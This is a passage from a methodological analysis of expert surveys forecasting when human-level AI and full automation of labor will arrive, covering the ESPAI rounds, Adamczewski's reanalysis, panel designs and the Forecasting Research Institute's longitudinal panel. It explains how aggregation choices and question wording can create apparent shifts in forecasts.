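Grace and colleagues check the 2023 shift by comparing the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, with the combined 2022 figure, 37 years. The 2023 forecast would have been shorter than the 2022 forecast even if the 2023 survey had used only the framing that produces later dates.

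The margin is smaller than it looks because 14 months passed between the surveys. Thirty-four years from October 2023 is 2057, and the combined 2022 forecast was 2060, so the check establishes a shift of only two or three years.

The fixed-years group's forecast moved earlier by more than this check shows. A combined 50% year always lies between those of the two groups, and the fixed-years group gave later dates in 2022 too, so its 2022 figure must have been more than the combined 37 years. The exact size of the shift is unclear because Grace and colleagues give separate figures for the two framings only for 2023.

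The significance test, which found a 12.5-year difference, directly compared answers from the fixed-probabilities half across years. Because the framing was the same each time, a change in the mix of framings can't have produced the result.

The fixed-years half is harder to compare this way because the same words refer to different calendar years in each round. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey, by 2042 in 2022 and by 2043 in 2023. A researcher who answered 30% in both 2016 and 2023 has moved that forecast from 2036 to 2043. To compare the probability of HLMI by 2043 in two rounds, an analyst has to estimate what earlier respondents would have said about 2043, which they weren't asked about. Tom Adamczewski, who carried out the reanalysis, gives this as one reason for fitting a full curve to each person's answers.

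### From three answers to one date

Both framings produce three pairs per person, each with a time *t* and a probability *p*. A fixed-probabilities respondent might give (5 years, 10%), (20 years, 50%) and (50 years, 90%). The team turns the pairs from all respondents into a single date in three steps.

First, it fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises toward 100%:

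*F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx*

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and *Γ(k)* is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three points, by making this sum as small as possible:

*(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²*

Next, the team averages the curves of all *N* respondents at each point in time:

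*A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N*

Finally, it finds the time *T* at which the average *A(T)* reaches 0.5, then adds *T* to the survey date.

Ana and Ben are two invented respondents in 2023. Ana expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33 years. Ben gives the same chances for periods five times as long, roughly 8, 50 and 166 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 fits both sets of answers almost exactly, and the formula then simplifies to *F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)*, where *m* is the respondent's 50% time.

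| Years from 2023 | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 75% | 24% | 49.6% |
| 20.3 | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| 30 | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

Averaging the two curves gives an aggregate forecast of 20.3 years, or 2043. If another team averaged the two 50% times from the same answers, it would get 30 years, or 2053. A reader comparing the two figures would see a ten-year delay, even though Ana's and Ben's answers had not changed.

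Averaging the curves also gives people with early dates more influence over the result. If Ben doubles all his numbers, moving his 50% time from 50 years to 100, the aggregate rises by less than six years, to 26. If Ana instead halves hers, moving her 50% time from 10 years to 5, the aggregate falls by more than seven years, to 13. That is a larger change than Ana's own, even though Ben's forecast stays the same. So the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 does not mean that the typical researcher's 50% year moved by 13 years, although the trimmed means, which average individual 50% times, suggest that the two shifts were close in this case.

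The handling of "never" answers could also vary between rounds, and the documentation is inconsistent on this point. Grace and colleagues describe the 100-million-year rule in one passage without limiting it to 2023, but say in another that for 2022 they used the highest number of years any other respondent gave. The choice hardly affects the averaged curves, since either value puts the event far beyond this century, and the team reports that its analysis was insensitive to the number chosen.

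### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In a reanalysis published by AI Impacts (2024) in December, Adamczewski tested how much the 2023 results depend on these choices. He changed the type of curve, the measure of fit and the method of combining respondents' answers, and also tried merging the HLMI question with its counterpart on occupations.

The gamma curve has an obvious weakness. With only two adjustable numbers it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. In the worst 15% or so of cases the fit nearly ignores one of them. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski traces this to the sum of squares, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. He prefers the log loss,

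*−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]*

which penalises false near-certainty much more heavily. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Neither change affected the aggregate much. Most of the individual fits were already acceptable, and in the bad fits Adamczewski shows, the curve missed the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. The fixed-years answers roughly confirm the gamma-curve result. Their average probability was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years, and a straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, compared with 34 years for the gamma curves.

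Replacing the average of the curves with their median has a larger effect, but mostly away from the middle of the curve. For near-term dates, a minority of respondents who give HLMI a high probability pull the average above the median. For distant dates, a minority of sceptics pull it below. The two curves therefore cross, and for HLMI they cross near the 50% level. Adamczewski reports that his method and the original one give very similar 50% years. The 10% and 20% years depend much more on the choice of method, so keeping the method unchanged matters even more when comparing those years between rounds than when comparing 50% years. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

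Merging the two questions changes the date most. Adamczewski regards tasks and occupations as two framings of one question, and he wanted a single headline result because people tend to quote only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Among 20 works citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. He pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight, although more than twice as many people had answered about tasks.

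| How the 2023 answers are processed | 50% year | Difference from the published date |
|---|---|---|
| Both framings, gamma curves, average (published) | 2047 | |
| Fixed-probabilities half only | about 2040 | 7 years earlier |
| Fixed-years half only | about 2057 | 10 years later |
| Both framings, flexible curves, median | close to 2047 | small |
| As in the previous row, with occupations merged in | 2073 | 26 years later |

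All five rows describe the same survey. A hurried reader could also mistake the merged version's *20%* year, 2048, for the published 50% year, because the two are almost the same.

### Whether the 2022–2023 shift depends on the method

Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 round, so nobody has yet shown how applying the same alternative calculations to the 2022 answers would affect the shift. In the published comparison, Grace and colleagues used one method for both rounds, fitting gamma curves and averaging them. Adamczewski says all earlier ESPAI analyses also used this method.

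That method could explain the shift only if a different curve or average moved the 2022 date by about a decade and left the 2023 date almost unchanged. This is hard to believe when the two surveys asked the same questions and collected the same kinds of answers. The test on the fixed-probabilities half is stronger evidence, because it uses neither the curves nor the averaging and still finds a difference of similar size. The shift would therefore very probably remain under a different method, though its size might change by a few years.

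Small differences in processing still occur. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, he reproduced the HLMI date of 2047 exactly, but got 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116. The earlier analyses used computer notebooks that someone had to run by hand in a particular, undocumented order. His new code makes the calculation repeatable and lets anyone change one setting at a time.

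Even a discrepancy of a few years can mislead. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give a 50% year of 2061, while *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058. Starting from 2058 would make the forecast appear to move two years later between 2016 and 2022, instead of one year earlier, and would reduce the move earlier between 2016 and 2023 from 14 years to 11. The 2061 figure is better to use because Grace and colleagues report it in the same series as their 2022 and 2023 results.

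### The 2024 calculation

It is not yet clear whether the 2024 results are comparable with this series. The answer format is less of a concern, because AI Impacts keeps its framings from round to round. It is less certain that the calculation stayed the same, because AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, does not describe how the team combined the answers or mention recalculating earlier rounds.

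Adamczewski's report gives a reason to suspect a change in the calculation. It says that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. The code can also run the original method, but he recommended merging tasks and occupations, and using the 20% and 80% years instead of a single 50% year. If the team followed his advice on merging, a shift towards earlier forecasts might look like a shift towards later ones. For example, if researchers' forecasts under the merged method had moved from 2073 to 2063, they would have come forward by ten years, but anyone comparing 2063 with the familiar 2047 would think they had moved back by 16.

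In that case the right 2023 figure to compare it with is 2073, which Adamczewski has already calculated. No equivalent exists for 2016 or 2022, so a merged 2024 result could be compared only with 2023 unless AI Impacts also reprocessed the older answers.

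## The same surveys' questions on jobs and specific tasks

The question on occupations, which Adamczewski merged with the one on tasks, can also be compared like for like across years, as can the questions on four single occupations and a few dozen specific tasks. If researchers had simply come to expect everything sooner, all these forecasts should have moved earlier along with the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Most of them did move earlier between 2022 and 2023, by a few months to 48 years. But most of those that go back to 2016 were later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one.

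### Every occupation

AI Impacts calls the event in this question full automation of labor (FAOL), which occurs "when all occupations are fully automatable". In the wording printed by Grace and colleagues, an occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". As with HLMI, respondents should ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage and think about feasibility, not adoption.

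| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Answers to the question | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Years from the 50% year for HLMI to the one for FAOL | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The 50% year moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, while the HLMI forecast moved earlier both times, by one year and then by 13. The 10% year also moved later and then earlier, ending one year later than it began. For the 2016 50% year, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table. The later date matches the 122 years in the original paper, but the two-year difference is small compared with the changes in the 50% year.

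The drop in 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, the trimmed mean fell by 37.5 years (*p* = .0052). But the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 62 years. Grace and colleagues report no such test for the rise between 2016 and 2022. That 28-year rise is based on much smaller samples and could easily be noise.

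The change of venues in 2023 explains little of the drop. Respondents from the original two conferences and those from the added venues differed by about six years on the year by which FAOL had a 50% chance of happening. The added venues supplied 42% of the sample, so including them can't have moved the result by as much as three years.

A weakness in the calculation affects FAOL more than HLMI. The furthest date in the fixed-years framing was 50 years ahead, but the 2023 FAOL forecast is 93 years ahead. For many respondents, the date comes from the fitted curve, which always climbs to 100% eventually, even for someone who doubts that machines will ever do every job. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, published by AI Impacts, the curve reaches 80% in 2843 for occupations and in 2110 for tasks.

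### Truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers

Before they reached the FAOL question, the same respondents forecast when four occupations would become fully automatable. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, and forecast that one too. Grace and colleagues' test of the fixed-probabilities half shows how much shorter the expected waits were in 2023 than in 2022:

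| Occupation | Reduction in the wait (trimmed means) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Respondent's own choice of a late occupation | 31.7 years | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |

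The aggregate forecasts, which use both framings, moved earlier for all four named occupations. AI Impacts put the change for AI researchers at 25 years. Forecasts for truck drivers did not change in the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, so the earlier aggregate date must come from the other half or from the curve fitting. About one in ten of the AI researchers who saw the fixed-probabilities version of the question about their own occupation skipped it, the highest rate for any question.

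Only the forecast for automating the job of AI researcher moved earlier than it was in 2016. The original paper on the 2016 survey gave 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons, and researchers gave later dates for all three in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues' 2023 chart ranks truck drivers after a task that VentureBeat lists as 12 years away, so the 2023 forecast for them is 2035 at the earliest, at least eight years later than the 2016 forecast. Researchers expected truck drivers to be automated in 11 years when surveyed in 2016, and in at least 12 years when surveyed in 2023.

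Judging by these three occupations alone, AI researchers grew more cautious between 2016 and 2023, but their HLMI forecasts in the same surveys suggest the opposite.

### Thirty-two tasks with unchanged descriptions

The task questions have a lower threshold than the HLMI questions. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Each respondent forecast four tasks, and in 2023 each task received around 250 estimates. Of the 39 tasks in that round, 32 had appeared in 2022 with identical wording.

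Researchers gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11. Tossing a coin 32 times would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the count alone is weak evidence. The average shift, 1.0 year earlier, is stronger evidence. The shifts had a standard deviation of 2.0 years, which over 32 tasks implies a standard error of about 0.35 years. Grace and colleagues report 0.18, about half that. With either standard error, the average shift is well away from zero, although the tasks are not fully independent because the same people answered several each.

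In the fixed-probabilities half, seven of the 32 differences for single tasks were significant at the 5% level, all toward earlier arrival. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences. As with HLMI, a little over a year of each difference is probably due just to the time between the surveys.

The largest drop was for writing a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. In 2016 the forecast for this task was 2049. AI Impacts gives about 2030 for the 2023 round and says the expected wait had more than halved since 2022. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, it put the reduction in the wait at about nine years, which implies a 2022 forecast of roughly 2038. The forecast therefore moved about 11 years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and about another eight in the next fourteen months.

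The forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The 50% year was 22 years away in 2023, and the trimmed means for the two years differ by a tenth of a year. The interval extends more than seven years in each direction, though, so the surveys could have missed a moderate shift.

The longer comparison is harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues report that, for 18 tasks asked about in 2016, the forecast dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. But the 2016 survey included 32 narrow tasks, according to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a forum post on how those forecasts turned out. Grace and colleagues say they carried over every task from 2016 but do not explain why they compare only 18.

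The minor edits that AI Impacts made to some descriptions might be the reason. The 32 tasks were identical in 2022 and 2023, so any edits to them before the 2024 round must date from between 2016 and 2022. The team may have left the edited tasks out of the comparison, but this is a guess. Much of the 2016 text survived. Respondents in 2023 still read that deep networks often need hundreds of examples to learn to recognise an object, with references from 2015 and 2016. AI Impacts keeps a full list of differences between the surveys, which is worth checking before quoting a single task from both 2016 and 2022.

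The AI Impacts announcement of the 2024 round has no dates for FAOL, the occupations or the tasks, so for now all these series end in 2023.

### Tasks that machines may already have done

AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in the survey, including any it might have judged already achieved. For those tasks, the answers partly measure whether researchers have noticed that AI can do them. One likely example is writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. The 2016 forecast for this task was 2026, and by October 2023 ChatGPT had been available for almost a year.

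A respondent who thinks a task is already feasible can answer "zero years" but can't give a date in the past. The fitted curves start at zero probability on the day of the survey, so the 50% year always falls after that day. Suppose researchers in 2016 forecast a task for 2020, and a lab managed it that year. If the same question was asked again in 2022, the new forecast could not be earlier than 2022, so the task would count as having moved later even though the first forecast was correct.

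Some of the 15 moves to later dates since 2016 may have happened this way. Telling how many would require an outside judgement of which tasks machines can already do. *Scoring forecasts* attempts this for the tasks whose forecasts can now be settled. The occupations don't have this problem, because the 2016 dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons were all still in the future in 2023. The later dates for those three jobs therefore reflect either real changes of mind or a different mix of respondents.

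The same effect works against the reported trend between 2022 and 2023. Respondents who don't notice that a task has already been done may keep answering "in two years", which moves its forecast date later by the time between the surveys. Without such tasks, the average shift of 1.0 year would probably be somewhat larger.

### Why the shifts differ so much in size

Forecasts moved earlier by one year for the tasks, 13 for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. Much of the difference comes from how far away the events were expected to be, rather than from how much opinion changed. In 2023 researchers gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and a forecast eight years away can't move 13 years earlier.

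As a share of the time remaining, the two large shifts are almost the same. The wait for HLMI fell by 35%, from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL also fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93. Grace and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from the published figures.

Equal percentages are what the survey's calculation would produce if everyone had scaled down their answers by the same factor. Suppose each respondent in 2023 gave two-thirds of the years that a counterpart had given in 2022. Every individual curve would then reach each probability in two-thirds of the time, and so would the average curve *A*:

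*A₂₀₂₃(t) = A₂₀₂₂(1.5 t)*, and therefore *T₂₀₂₃ = ⅔ T₂₀₂₂*

Here *T* is the time until the average reaches 50%. Two-thirds of 37 is 25 and two-thirds of 142 is 95, close to the actual 24 and 93.

The typical task roughly fits this pattern. If a task was eight years away in the summer of 2022 and its wait shrank by a third, it would have been a little over five years away in October 2023. The wait would have fallen by 2.7 years, but more than a year of that is the time between the surveys, so the date would have moved only about a year and a half earlier, not far from the reported average of 1.0 years.

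The match at 50% could be partly luck, because the uncertainty about the FAOL shift is so large. At the 10% level, the wait for FAOL halved, from 28 years to 14, so respondents did not shrink the whole curve by one factor. The pattern also did not hold between 2016 and 2022, when the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37 but the wait for FAOL rose from about 120 years to 142.

The choice of measure still affects what a reader concludes. Moving the forecast for full automation 48 years closer sounds far more dramatic than moving the forecast for human-level AI 13 years closer, but both may reflect the same change in researchers' outlook on events they expected at different times.

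### The gap between every task and every occupation

In every round, the 50% year for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the one for HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't account for the gap. Grace and colleagues call it surprising, because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do all or nearly all of any job. The FAOL definition even uses "task" to mean an occupation, in a closing line about machines that could "carry out the task better and more cheaply".

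The same puzzle appears within the 2023 results. Respondents placed the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although machines that do every task better than people could presumably perform surgery and do AI research. They also put solving a famous open mathematical problem 27 years away, three years after HLMI.

The gap also appears in the 2016 survey's plain medians, which AI Impacts reports without fitted curves, so curve fitting does not create it. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median forecast was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for the occupations version. Both groups answered in the same format, so the format can't be the cause either.

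Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions. For example, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question could have allowed for a disruption and given later dates.

A rough calculation suggests that this is far from enough to explain the gap. In Adamczewski's rerun, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If the condition were the only difference, and a disruption ruled out full automation by that date, the chance of avoiding one could be at most 20/50, or 40%. Researchers would then have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that halts science before 2051. Nothing else in the results suggests that they are so pessimistic, and many respondents probably didn't weigh the instruction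 that carefully.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. People asked about FAOL had just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and then tried to think of a job that would be automated even later. Their most common choices were computing and mathematical occupations, followed by the sciences and health care. After giving a late date for such a job, a respondent can't consistently give an earlier date for *all* jobs. People asked about HLMI hadn't been asked to think of such a job. Any examples they had in mind were more likely to be tasks such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, most of which respondents expected AI to be able to do within a decade.

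People may also understand the words differently. "Task" suggests something short and well specified, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities, physical work and dealing with unexpected problems. Read that way, HLMI is easier to achieve than its definition implies. "Full automation of labor" may also sound like a change that has already happened in the economy. Sarma and colleagues read it that way in their review, writing that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents had instructions to ignore adoption. If professional analysts can make this mistake with the definition in front of them, some respondents to a 16-minute survey surely did too.

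In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But AI can reach human level in one research area long before it does in every job, so this estimate doesn't show which of the two questions better captures what researchers believe.

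Whatever its cause, the gap shows how much damage a careless comparison can do. The 69 years between the two questions in 2023 are more than five times the 13-year shift in HLMI. An analyst who compared the 2022 forecast for occupations with the 2023 forecast for tasks would find that human-level AI had moved 117 years closer in fourteen months. The opposite pairing would show a delay of 56 years:

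*FAOL 2022 to HLMI 2023: −48 − 69 = −117*

*HLMI 2022 to FAOL 2023: −13 + 69 = +56*

Using an earlier round's gap to convert HLMI forecasts into FAOL forecasts would not have worked well. The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, so adding the 2022 gap to the 2023 HLMI forecast would have given 2151 for FAOL, 35 years later than that survey's forecast. A ratio would have worked better, since the wait for FAOL was nearly four times the wait for HLMI in both 2022 and 2023. In 2016, however, it was less than three times as long.

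AI Impacts admitted in its summary of the 2022 round to "biasedly" leaving the occupations data out of the headline forecast. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between years as long as every date comes from the same question. But "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" reflects responses to only one of two very similar questions, and responses to the other put the date at 2116.

### The Millennium Prize task

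AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023, including one in which a machine receives a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening within 27 years, by around 2050, which is some 20 years later than their 50% date for writing a best-selling novel. Earlier surveys didn't include the question, so it can't show whether forecasts have shifted.

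The task allows no further human input, so on a literal reading, a proof would not count if a mathematician had steered the machine part of the way to it.

The rest of the wording is more lenient. A task is feasible if a leading lab *could* get a machine to do it within a year, even if nobody has done it yet. The problem can also be any long-standing one on the list, not just one of the seven with a prize.

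If AI Impacts repeats the question, two respondents who agree about what machines can do in mathematics could still give different dates because they disagree about how much guidance counts as human input.

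## Asking the same people the same question again

The 13-year shift in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from comparing one set of researchers in 2022 with another in 2023. Based on indirect checks, the change in respondents is unlikely to explain much of the shift. A panel, which asks the same people again, tests this directly because new respondents can't affect the average.

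### How an average moves when nobody revises

Suppose half the researchers in a field firmly expect HLMI in 2040 and the other half in 2080. A survey team draws ten of them and happens to get four from the first group and six from the second. Three years later it draws ten others and gets six from the first group and four from the second.

| | Expect 2040 | Expect 2080 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
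| First survey | 4 | 6 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Second survey | 6 | 4 | 2056 | 2040 |

The mean moves eight years earlier and the median moves forty years earlier, even though nobody has changed their mind. Larger samples would reduce random variation in who is sampled, but they wouldn't help if one camp had become more willing to answer surveys.

If some people answer both times, and both surveys have the same number of respondents, the change in the mean splits into two parts:

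*change in the mean = s × R + (1 − s) × (N − D)*

*s* is the share of respondents who took part both times, and *R* is their average revision. *N* is the average forecast of the newcomers in the second survey, and *D* is the average first-survey forecast of the people who dropped out. In the invented example, *s* is zero, so the whole change is *N − D*, or 2056 − 2064. If a panel keeps all its members, *s* is 1 and the whole change is *R*.

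The two parts can also cancel out. If half the respondents return with forecasts ten years earlier than before, and the newcomers' forecasts are ten years later than the dropouts' were, the mean does not change, and a reader would conclude that opinion was stable.

A panel also needs fewer people. In two separate samples, the large differences between optimists and sceptics add noise to both means. A panel compares each person's two answers, which multiplies the standard error of the change by √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If *r* is 0.75, the standard error halves, and a panel of 100 measures the change as precisely as two separate samples of 400 each.

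Panels have weaknesses too. Members drop out, and answering questions about AI repeatedly may make those who remain think harder about it than their colleagues do. A panel of researchers who published in 2015 can show how that cohort has revised its forecasts, but it leaves out many of the people now working on AI, who entered the field later.

### The 2016 respondents, three years later

Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University led the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*. The team contacted new researchers as well as all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI, and believed it was the first to ask the same people again for forecasts of AI progress. Eighty-four of the 2016 respondents replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier HLMI forecasts.

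These 49 people read the 2016 definition and instructions again, and each got the same framing as before. The team even kept the accidental 40-year option.

The new respondents read a different definition, of "human-level" machine intelligence. Machines would collectively have to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those listed in O*NET, a widely used dataset of what current occupations involve. This definition is easier to meet in most respects, since machines may fail at almost a tenth of the tasks and there is no condition on cost.

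The panel's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, its 10% year from 2037 to 2042, and its 90% year from 2105 to 2134.

The team combined the answers by taking the median of each of the two gamma-curve parameters across respondents, whereas the ESPAI averages the curves. The panel's dates therefore don't belong in the ESPAI series. The team also applied its method to the original answers from the 2016 survey, which is why there is a competing figure of 2058 for that survey.

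Fourteen years is a large shift, but chance could have produced it. The panel's two curves are furthest apart at 2075, where the chance of HLMI fell from 67.5% to 48.8%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Using a randomization test, the team estimated that a gap of that size would appear about one time in nine if the year of the survey made no difference (*p* = .11). A second randomization test, based on the overall distance between the curves, gave *p* = .10.

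The raw answers of the two halves of the panel point in different directions:

| Framing | Forecast | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
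| | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The half of respondents given fixed probabilities hardly changed their forecasts. Their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by seven years, but about half of that time had passed between the surveys, so the date moved from roughly 2063 to 2059. The half given fixed years became much more sceptical. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though that period ended three years later in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one. Tested separately, the changes give *p* = .86 for the first group and *p* = .026 for the second. With two tests, the usual threshold for significance is .025 for each, so the second result narrowly misses it.

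The delay to 2076 thus seems to come mainly from 22 people. In 2019, at least half of them gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance within 40 years. They never named a 50% year, so that year comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond any date they were asked about.

With so few people, one person's answer can also change the mean a lot. In the fixed-probabilities half, the mean wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125. A single respondent whose answer went from 10,000 years to 1,000 would account for the whole drop.

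### What 49 people can show

If all 49 researchers had changed their forecasts, at least 32 would have had to move in the same direction for a simple count to be significant at the 5% level. A panel of this size can therefore detect a widespread move in one direction, but it can easily miss a shift of several years. The results make it unlikely that these researchers had moved their forecasts much earlier by 2019, but leave open whether they had moved them later.

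It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the other 2016 respondents. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates. The 49 had already given slightly later dates in 2016, with a 50% year of 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample processed in the same way. This difference doesn't undermine a comparison of the panel's own answers in 2016 and 2019, but the result might not apply to the whole sample if the missing people would have revised their forecasts differently.

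The panel does cast doubt on the paper's main finding about change over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes forecasts as stable, because the 50% year was 2058 for the 2016 sample and 2060 for the new respondents in 2019. But the new respondents had the easier definition. If the panel's revision is taken as the change under the old wording, the formula for a false shift gives the wording gap:

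*+2 = +14 + (−12)*

On this reading, a change in opinion moved the forecast 14 years later, the easier wording moved it 12 years earlier, and the two nearly cancelled out. The calculation depends on the 14-year shift, which might be noise. Even so, the closeness of 2058 and 2060 is weak evidence that opinion was stable, because both the people and the question had changed. If the shift was real, it didn't last. When a new sample of researchers answered the original question in the 2022 ESPAI, they gave almost the same date as in 2016.

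The team also asked about milestones such as writing a best-selling novel, but changed the wording of these questions for everyone. In 2016 a milestone counted once it was feasible for a leading lab, while in 2019 someone had to have achieved it and made it public. The 2019 standard is harder to meet, so an earlier date that year should mean that beliefs had shifted by at least the difference between the two dates. New respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, and their date for the novel was almost 25 years earlier.

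The reasoning holds for a panel, where the same people answer each time. When the samples differ, the new respondents may already have been more optimistic. The fixed-years options for milestones also changed from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, which may have encouraged earlier dates. The 41 returning respondents who forecast milestones showed no significant change overall, and those in the fixed-probabilities half gave longer waits than before (*p* = .04), as one would expect from a harder question.

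A second attempt at a panel followed in 2022, when AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions as before instead of a new random selection. Some of these people could have supplied three forecasts over six years. AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey describes this "matched panel" but gives no results for it. Any results would cover only the period in which the main forecast hardly moved. Testing the 13-year shift would require people who answered in both 2022 and 2023.

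### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month and also tracks the views of the general public. In its working paper on the project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute calls the panel's successful forecasters "superforecasters". It asks new questions most months, but in spring 2026 it repeated one from its first survey, in summer 2025.

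The repeated question concerns how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculates the average level each person expects. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found a rise in both groups:

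| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' rise is the same as if each of them had moved 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters had changed from level 7 to level 8 by spring.

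This comparison is unusually clean because the same people answered both times and the question uses a calendar year. Anyone who hasn't changed their mind should give the same answer again, so there is no need to correct for the nine months between the surveys.

The panel also reveals individual changes that two fresh samples would have hidden. Over nine months, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, while the averages rose slightly. Some of this movement is surely measurement error, since few people could reproduce the probabilities they gave the previous summer. But random error would mostly cancel in the average, so it is a poor explanation for the rise in both groups. Practice is a more serious concern, because the panel was on its eighth survey about AI by spring and its members may no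 longer revise their forecasts as other experts do.

None of this gives an arrival date for AGI, and a shift of a fifth of a level can't be converted into years. A panelist could raise the expected impact because AGI seems closer, but could also raise it without changing their AGI date, because existing systems are spreading faster through the economy.

The institute did ask for a date in the spring 2026 survey. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The standard is human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to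 happen, if it does.

The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. If we treat the median expert's answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 by linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. Comparing the 2050 figure with an unconditional 50% year would therefore create a false shift of about seven years.

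Later users will also have to check the definition of AGI. A footnote in the institute's post summarises it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text.

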